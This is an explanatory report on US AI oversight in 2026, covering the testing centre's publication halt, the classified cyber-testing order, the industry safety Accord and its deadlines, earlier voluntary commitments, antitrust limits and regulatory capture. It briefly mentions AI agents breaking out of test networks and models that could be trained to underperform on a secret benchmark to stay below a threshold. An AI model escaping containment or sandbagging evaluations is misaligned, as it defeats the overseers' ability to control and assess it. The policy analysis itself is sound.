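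More recently, the centre's best-known public reports have been about Chinese models. In May 2026 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine widely used public benchmarks and PortBench, an internal test in which a model rewrites command-line tools from one programming language into another. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the centre did not need DeepSeek's permission to test it, and DeepSeek could not punish the centre by withholding access.

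In June the White House told the centre to stop publishing such evaluations. Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, gives national security as the reason. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) adds that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, which was to apply until the government had carried out the June executive order. The Standing is a weak source, and it also claims that the centre had published more than 40 evaluations, whereas NIST said only that it had completed that many. If The Standing is right about the condition, the halt has lasted longer than intended. The White House announced in early August that the order's testing framework was finished, but AP found in November that the centre was still not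 publishing its research.

Members of Congress objected before August, the date AP gives. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presents publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge, and *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites the DeepSeek evaluation. On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) connects this with the lack of a permanent director.

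The halt was not complete, since at least one unflattering result, about a foreign model and produced with a foreign partner, became public after the White House's instruction. Khanna (2026) quotes the American centre and British institute's July evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

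National security is a good reason to withhold some results, such as a detailed account of how a model broke into a test network, which could help someone repeat the attack elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a comparison on public benchmarks, which any competent laboratory can run itself, or a finding that a Chinese chatbot repeats its government's position on Taiwan. The AI Action Plan had called for evaluating Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and publishing the results "as appropriate". The halt seems to cover more than secrecy requires, unless the White House wants to approve each report before publication.

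### Executive Order 14409

The June order, Executive Order 14409, set up another route for testing models before release and put intelligence and security agencies in charge. The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gives three departments 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar operations. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. The departments must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their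 assessments with developers and researchers as they see fit.

The same departments then design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The government and the company choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example of such partners.

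The 30 days therefore run up to the first limited release rather than the public one. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October. The government's access would start on 2 August at the earliest. The developer could also wait until 25 August, because the order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. The government must protect the model's confidentiality and the company's intellectual property in the meantime.

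The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This is an important promise to the industry, but it limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic that same month without contradicting the order. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under it, and its practical remedy is to stop taking part.

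The order was a demotion for the testing centre, at least on cyberattacks. The centre chairs TRAINS, and the NSA is one of its members. Under the order, the NSA's director makes the determination, and NIST, the centre's parent, is among those the departments consult. The order doesn't name the centre. It also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, so testing for those risks still depends on the older agreements.

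The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for hackers. The order provides no new money and relies on what Congress has already given the agencies.

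On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary AI testing framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that an official said the work had met its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it. The framework depends on developers' willingness to join, and outsiders can't tell whether any have joined without seeing its terms.

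A group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked about this almost at once, in a letter dated 4 August, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, including the public process and standards behind it, and gave it 30 days to reply. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that companies and customers need to know the rules in advance, and that clear standards would still allow the government to act quickly against a real danger.

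In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the design itself. She objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company the government turns down cannot tell why. She recommends bringing in independent assessors and publishing the criteria.

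The order's wording is a little less clear than this criticism suggests. The sentence that names the NSA's director comes straight after the passage on setting the threshold, but the order refers only to "the Federal Government" when it covers judging a particular model. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the agencies that run the benchmark will supply the evidence about each model, and the officials the director must consult all work for the same president. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model will pass without anyone outside noticing, and if it is too low, a developer may suspect an error but will probably not have the data to prove it.

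The benchmark itself may still need to be secret, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test, or to do badly on it to stay below the threshold. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who checks the scoring, how often, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

### How the centre is governed

The Commerce Department set up what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The centre outlasted that order, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and purpose. No statute establishes it, so another secretary could change it again or close it.

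CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small for its work. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, by the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the bill has little chance in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats found a provision overriding state laws too broad. In late June lawmakers tried to add a similar sum to another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule stopped their amendments before anyone formally introduced them. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It is a little unusual for a tester's clients to lobby for its budget, though a company might want a stronger tester for good reasons, such as a fair comparison with its rivals.

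The centre's leadership, like its legal position, has been unstable. Collin Burns was director for only days in April. Financial Express, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had previously worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, including the Pentagon. This suggests that whoever hired him either didn't ask about his previous employment or didn't object to it. Having worked for a company the centre tests is a real conflict of interest, and an administration could object to it on principle. But it would then also have to object to former staff of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which would leave few candidates who have worked on the most advanced models.

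Fall, who replaced Burns, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The administration gave no reason for his resignation. Shortly before he left, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV notes that the testing centre did not.

AP's report that the centre now answers informally to the White House relies on the two former officials who spoke anonymously. They know of the conversations, but AP does not name the office involved or say what the staff have to report. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding.

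Critics worry about deference to the industry and also about political influence on decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, sees a broader move to treat model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He told AP that decisions of such public consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

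Others reply, with some reason, that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The centre has little influence where it is now. The June order gave the main role in cyber testing to the NSA, and Gold Eagle left the centre out. An official who can get the president's attention may do more for a small agency than a good report that nobody in the White House reads. But Congress decides the budget, so the president's support would help there only if he chose to press Congress for it. The instruction to stop publishing also came from the White House. If the centre grows by moving closer to the president but still cannot publish, only the government will learn more about the models.

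An informal reporting line also makes it harder to hold the right person accountable. When a statute or published order sets out who reports to whom, members of Congress know whom to ask why a report never appeared. Under an informal line, the acting director is formally responsible for a decision that someone else may have made. Staff may also be unsure whether a request from the White House is an instruction.

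The centre's purpose is also less clear than it was in 2024. Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, have promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access AI companies can limit and whose services they can end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked AP "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" The best answer is probably the classified tests, since a private firm cannot easily get the knowledge of weapons and foreign intelligence operations that TRAINS brings together. However, the results of these tests are the least likely to become public.

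### The British institute

The closest comparison is the UK AI Security Institute, which works with the American centre under a separate memorandum. The institute has roughly $80 million a year, according to AP's comparison of the two budgets. That lets it employ more specialists and run longer tests, with less need to borrow people from other agencies.

Britain's AI Security Institute has little more legal power than its American counterpart. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute lets it demand a model from a developer, so it too depends on companies agreeing to cooperate. Most leading developers are also American, so Britain has less to offer them in contracts and less to threaten them with than the United States does. A company that lost patience with the institute could stop sharing unreleased models with it and still sell its products in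 Britain.

The institute has still published findings unwelcome to developers, including the 2024 results on Claude and the 2026 results on Kimi K3. The Claude report is the better evidence of independence. Moonshot had already made its model freely available and had no access to withdraw, whereas Anthropic could have withheld its next model but instead signed a renegotiated agreement with the American centre. This is only one case, and other companies might react differently, particularly if a report came out just before a large contract or a stock market listing. But it suggests that a tester without legal powers can publish an unwelcome result and keep its access. The American halt in June also came from the White House, not from a developer that had threatened to leave.

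## Voluntary commitments and how they are followed up

Unlike the testing agreements, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives government evaluators no access to unreleased models. It calls for each developer to build its own system of checks, in which the only outsider is an auditor or evaluator working with the company. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The outlet is partisan, but it quotes the clauses at length.

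### The Accord's four layers

The Accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its job is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
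3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a developer has an agent look for security holes in a practice network, and the agent finds a way onto the internet. The controls should detect this and stop it. The internal team should have tested the alarm beforehand and should now make sure engineers close the gap. The auditor checks whether all this works in practice, and the board committee asks the chief executive why the gap was there.

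The example resembles the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. By September, Anthropic had reported four such break-ins, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They say that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they are committed to the steps either way.

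### What the text leaves out

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. The Accord gives the safety auditor no comparable standards. The auditor assesses only whether the controls operate as the company intended. If a developer chooses to test for biological risks once a year, the auditor can confirm that it does so, but has no basis in the Accord for objecting that this is too seldom. The standards that the companies promised to write together could fill this gap, but until the companies write them, six auditors could approve six quite different systems.

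Business Standard points out that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a test method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pays it, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can lose their licences and investors can sue them.

The agreement also has no penalties, and it had no timetable when the companies signed it. None of its four layers requires anyone to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so the public might learn that an audit took place but not what it found. A company could still publish its report voluntarily, and one with a good report probably would. A missing report would therefore be a bad sign, but a weak one, because companies can also have genuine security reasons for withholding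 a report.

The clause on the board committee does not define "independent". At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director. A committee there could meet the usual tests of independence, such as having no business ties with the company, and still find it hard to overrule him.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the clause on future law vague but thinks it keeps a tougher federal regime possible. That would be a weak threat of legislation (a "shadow of hierarchy"), and Trump weakened it further the same day by praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He called the Accord "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the United States will therefore stick to self-regulation. In *White House Announces AI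 Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees a change of direction since the June order on government review of models. The clause might also suit the signatories. A company that already pays for auditors has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too, and a law that codified "these steps" would adopt what the industry had drafted.

### Who drafted it and who signed

Zuckerberg seems to have done most of the drafting. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September. Huang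 gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped to shape the text. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Semafor and Politico each spoke to several and reached similar conclusions. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

Because the text came from Zuckerberg, it was unlikely to include the slowdown that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted, but a draft from Amodei might not have won the signatures of Meta and Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the result to reporters as "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

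The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in person. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company on a day when Sam Altman was speaking at its developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and their reasons are unclear. Both had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the European code, so they evidently do not object to voluntary promises in general.

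### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton chairs it, with two vice chairs from the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon. Its leaders also include Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. According to Hindustan Times, Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members, and the charter lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

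Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump promised the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Outreach gives a group much less influence than a seat on the Force would. A consumer group that disagrees with the Force's conclusions can send a letter, but it cannot vote on them or, presumably, see the drafts.

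The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. The Force must report to the president by then on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

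Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's representative, is building a system for laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). According to the White House, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

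Lori Trahan, the Democratic representative who helped to draft the Great American AI Act, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by the authority of Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's point applies to the whole arrangement, because a president created the Force by announcement and another can end it the same way, leaving no one in government to follow up the companies' promises. The Accord working group still goes further than the 2023 commitments did, because named officials are now responsible for asking the companies what they have done.

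### The deadlines of December 2026

The meeting on 3 December was the first visible result of this follow-up. The Force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four central goals of the Accord, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House's statement used stronger verbs for some promises than for others.

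| What each company is to do | Verb in the reported statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | "agreed to" | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | "agreed to" | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan for putting technical controls in place | "agreed to" | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for its controls | "committed to" | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 |

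A company will have kept its commitment even if its board committee has not met by February, as long as it tried. The softer wording may have an innocent reason, since directors often meet only once a quarter and some companies may need to recruit new ones. But under the Accord, the committee receives the auditor's report and has to make the company act on it. If the committee is late, the auditor may have nobody to report to except the managers whose work is under review.

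By the end of December, the companies are due to produce a plan for technical controls, which a developer could satisfy with one that finishes in 2028. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the statement as calling for "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotation is consistent with CNA's shorter one. The minimum standards due a month later are more demanding, though each company apparently sets its own, and "minimum" could mean almost anything.

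The order of the dates is also a little odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. An auditor hired early could help write good standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Financial regulators restrict this kind of double role for the same reason.

None of the deadlines had arrived when the White House published its statement, so the Accord had no record of compliance yet. The last deadline falls twelve days before the Force's report is due, so the Force could tell the president which companies were on time. The public would learn this only if someone published it.

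### Three earlier models

The Accord had three predecessors that differ in useful ways. In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. They would:

- test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, with help from outside experts;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect their model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals them can use to run the model;
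- encourage outsiders to report flaws;
- develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI to help with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Several of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than those available at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on much the same subjects came into force. Congress never passed such a law, so the commitments, read literally, would still be in effect today, although the administration that received them has left office.

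The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were narrower but more demanding. The first 16 signatories included companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China as well as the United States. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise is much stronger than any in the Accord, which does not mention any circumstances in which a company should stop. But each company set its own thresholds and could set them high to avoid having to stop.

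The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Developers that sign this chapter must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model, usually bring in independent evaluators, and report serious incidents by set deadlines.

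| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| Outside check | Expert testing | Considered in each framework | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the results | Public, in model reports | Public, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | AI Office; summaries for the public in some cases | Board committee |
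| Condition for stopping | No | Yes, at the company's own threshold | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | No |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None |

The Accord calls for less publication than the 2023 commitments did, but more internal oversight through a board committee, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required. A board has powers that outside readers of a safety report lack, such as dismissing the chief executive, but it may be reluctant to use them while the company is raising money.

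Under the AI Act, which underlies the European code, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026 for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code itself. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $3 billion.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained why the company would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Meta may have preferred to argue with the regulator about the Act itself rather than accept a detailed interpretation of it in advance.

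xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation, and it described the copyright rules as overreach. This choice is easier to understand than Meta's if cost is the main concern. The copyright chapter deals with the data that developers collect for training, and a company catching up with its rivals wants as much of that as it can get.

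In the European case, a law accompanied the voluntary text, so Meta and xAI had to decide how they would comply. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, could leave the White House lunch without signing and did not have to explain why.

### How well companies kept their promises

The best measurement of compliance covers the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed by 2024 on a detailed scheme based on the eight promises, using only the companies' public disclosures. For example, they could check the promise on outside reports of flaws by looking for a published programme that invites and rewards such reports.

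The scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI, with an average of 53 per cent. The seven companies that signed first did better on average than those that joined later. They had more time, and most of them build the kind of model the commitments were written for. Apple joined last and may have had less to disclose.

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. A company with excellent security but no public account of it would get the same zero as one with no security. Companies have good reasons not to publish details that would help thieves, but the low scores mean that outsiders could not tell which of these companies had protected their weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can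 verify.

This method would not work well on the Accord. A researcher in 2027 could check whether a company announced the name of its auditor, but probably not what the auditor found. Outsiders might therefore be unable to measure whether the companies did better or worse on the Accord than on the 2023 commitments.

The Seoul commitments have a mixed record too. Many of the larger signatories published a framework by the Paris deadline. xAI published a draft in February 2025 but did not publish the final version until August.

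The most prominent dispute about an alleged breach concerned Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's abilities and safety tests. Google initially said the release was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

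The Seoul text commits companies to public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could reasonably say that a card in April was good enough. The politicians could reasonably answer that a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using the model, and that opening a model to the public counts as releasing it, whatever the company calls it. The dispute ended there because nobody had the authority to settle it. An accusation that a company had broken the Accord would also go unsettled, unless the Force's working group decided to act as a referee.

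A company can also change its promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, less careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

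The argument is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it. It is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, because that promise made no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change. A company that kept the pledge on paper and quietly ignored it would have looked better for a while. The case suggests that governments can rely on such promises least when competition is strongest, which is also when a company would lose the most by pausing.

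### The Frontier Model Forum

If competitors are going to pause or slow down together, they need somewhere to talk, and the obvious place is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. The Forum's members pay for it and, with several philanthropic donors, also set up a separate AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. The fund has more than $10 million, roughly the testing centre's budget for one year.

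In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and new abilities that could endanger public safety. If one company found a prompt that got its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it could warn the others, whose models may well have the same weakness. Without an agreement, the company's lawyers might have advised it to say nothing, since the warning reveals a fault in its own product.

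The agreement binds only members, and outsiders have no regular way of checking how much the members tell each other. The Forum's membership also differs from the list of Accord signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belonged to both groups. xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not Forum members when the Forum announced the agreement, while Amazon and Microsoft were members but did not sign the Accord. The Accord's regular meetings will therefore need a new body, or will leave out some of the companies if they are held within the Forum.

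### The limits of competition law

Competition law limits what the companies can agree to, wherever they meet. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally accept joint safety standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. They are much stricter about agreements on prices or output, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like an agreement on output.

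Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

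Companies can also use a shared standard to avoid effort. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over a cartel on cleaning diesel exhaust. The German carmakers had met to discuss the technology, which was legal, but they also agreed not to compete on cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that set minimum standards together could run the same risk if they reached an understanding that nobody would do more than the minimum. Such an agreement would be bad for safety as well as illegal.

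Sharing information is easier to defend under competition law than agreeing on conduct. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition problems. Warning other companies about a jailbreak resembles such an exchange, but telling them a release date or training budget does not. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left lawyers with less official guidance.

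Official encouragement alone doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices and said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that even tacit approval would give no immunity. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so the companies can ask one of the enforcers for his view. But his answer would not bind a state attorney general, or a smaller developer that sued because the new standards shut it out of the market.

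The law offers some protection. A 2004 statute reduces the damages a standards organisation may have to pay, provided it follows open and balanced procedures, but the statute does not cover participating companies. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Its conditions include government supervision of the meetings. The administration does not appear to have used this power for the Accord.

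## Regulatory capture inside a joint body

Regulatory capture concerns what companies in a joint body might do to the officials who sit on it with them, whereas antitrust law deals with what they might do to rivals and customers. Companies can capture an agency without breaking any law, and much of the conduct that leads to capture, such as explaining a model to the people who have to test it, is what the government invited them to do. Capture is therefore difficult to detect, though it is easy to allege.

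### From Stigler to Laffont and Tirole

The economist George Stigler published the classic theory of capture in 1971. He argued that an industry can get politicians to regulate in its favour by offering them votes and money. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade keep newcomers out. Later economists added more interest groups and gave politicians more motives, but kept the central idea that policy is for sale, as Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014).

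In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) model a legislature that relies on an agency for information about a firm that the legislature cannot get itself. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm may reward it for doing so.

Suppose a water company's yearly costs are either $80 million or $100 million, and only the agency can find out which. The agency discovers that they are $80 million. If it reports this, the legislature lets the company charge its customers $80 million in total. If it keeps quiet, the legislature has to allow $100 million, because a company with high costs would otherwise go bankrupt. The company would then keep the extra $20 million, so it would pay up to that amount for the agency's silence.

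The company could offer a well-paid job later on, or an easy life for the agency's head, instead of cash. Such favours usually cost the company more than they are worth to the official. If each dollar the company spends is worth 50 cents to the official, the best offer is worth $10 million, and the legislature has to make honest reporting worth at least that much. The temptation is smaller when the company gains less from silence, so if the two possible cost figures were only $4 million apart, a reward worth $2 million would be enough.

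The legislature can also reduce what the company stands to gain, for example by reimbursing most of the company's actual costs. The company would then have little to hide, but also little reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture pushes governments towards weak incentives of this sort.

They also found that an interest group has more power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance, because the group can pay the agency to withhold information. An earlier version of the paper, *The politics of government decision-making*, rejects the view that the group willing to pay the most captures the regulator. A consumer group that wants the $80 million figure published might be willing to pay a lot for it, but an honest agency would publish it without being paid.

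The model implies that a weak AI tester is hardly worth capturing. The US testing centre cannot stop a release and no longer publishes its research, so a developer gains little from its silence. If Congress let the centre block releases, each report could be worth billions to a developer, and the centre's staff would need much better pay and protection. The government's three-week ban on two Anthropic models in June may already have made the centre more worth capturing, because a worrying test result could now contribute to another ban.

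### Five channels in a joint AI body

A joint body depends on the companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who in this field mostly work for the dominant companies. It cites the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The testing centre depends on developers for both the models and explanations of how they work.

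If this dependence were leading to capture, the centre would report more gently on models it can get only from their developers than on open-weight models. It would also drop tests that developers disliked, even when there was no technical reason to. The centre's best-known recent reports are about Chinese open-weight models, but a government that regards AI as a contest with China would probably have chosen the same subjects without industry influence.

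Staff who move between the government and the companies are a more familiar worry. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014) separates two problems. An official may go easy on a company in the hope of a job there, or may come from the industry and still see things its way. The hope of a job is hard to police because it doesn't require an agreement. An official only has to notice which former colleagues the companies have hired.

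The evidence for this channel is more mixed than the theory suggests. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Hoping to get a job in the industry predicted the other two forms, but having worked there before did not.

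None of this explained much about how toughly the inspectors enforced the rules. An inspector could sympathise with a home's manager and still record a blocked fire exit. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career, and that restricting appointments from or to the industry is a flawed policy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time, so an agency could become softer even if none of its staff changed their minds.

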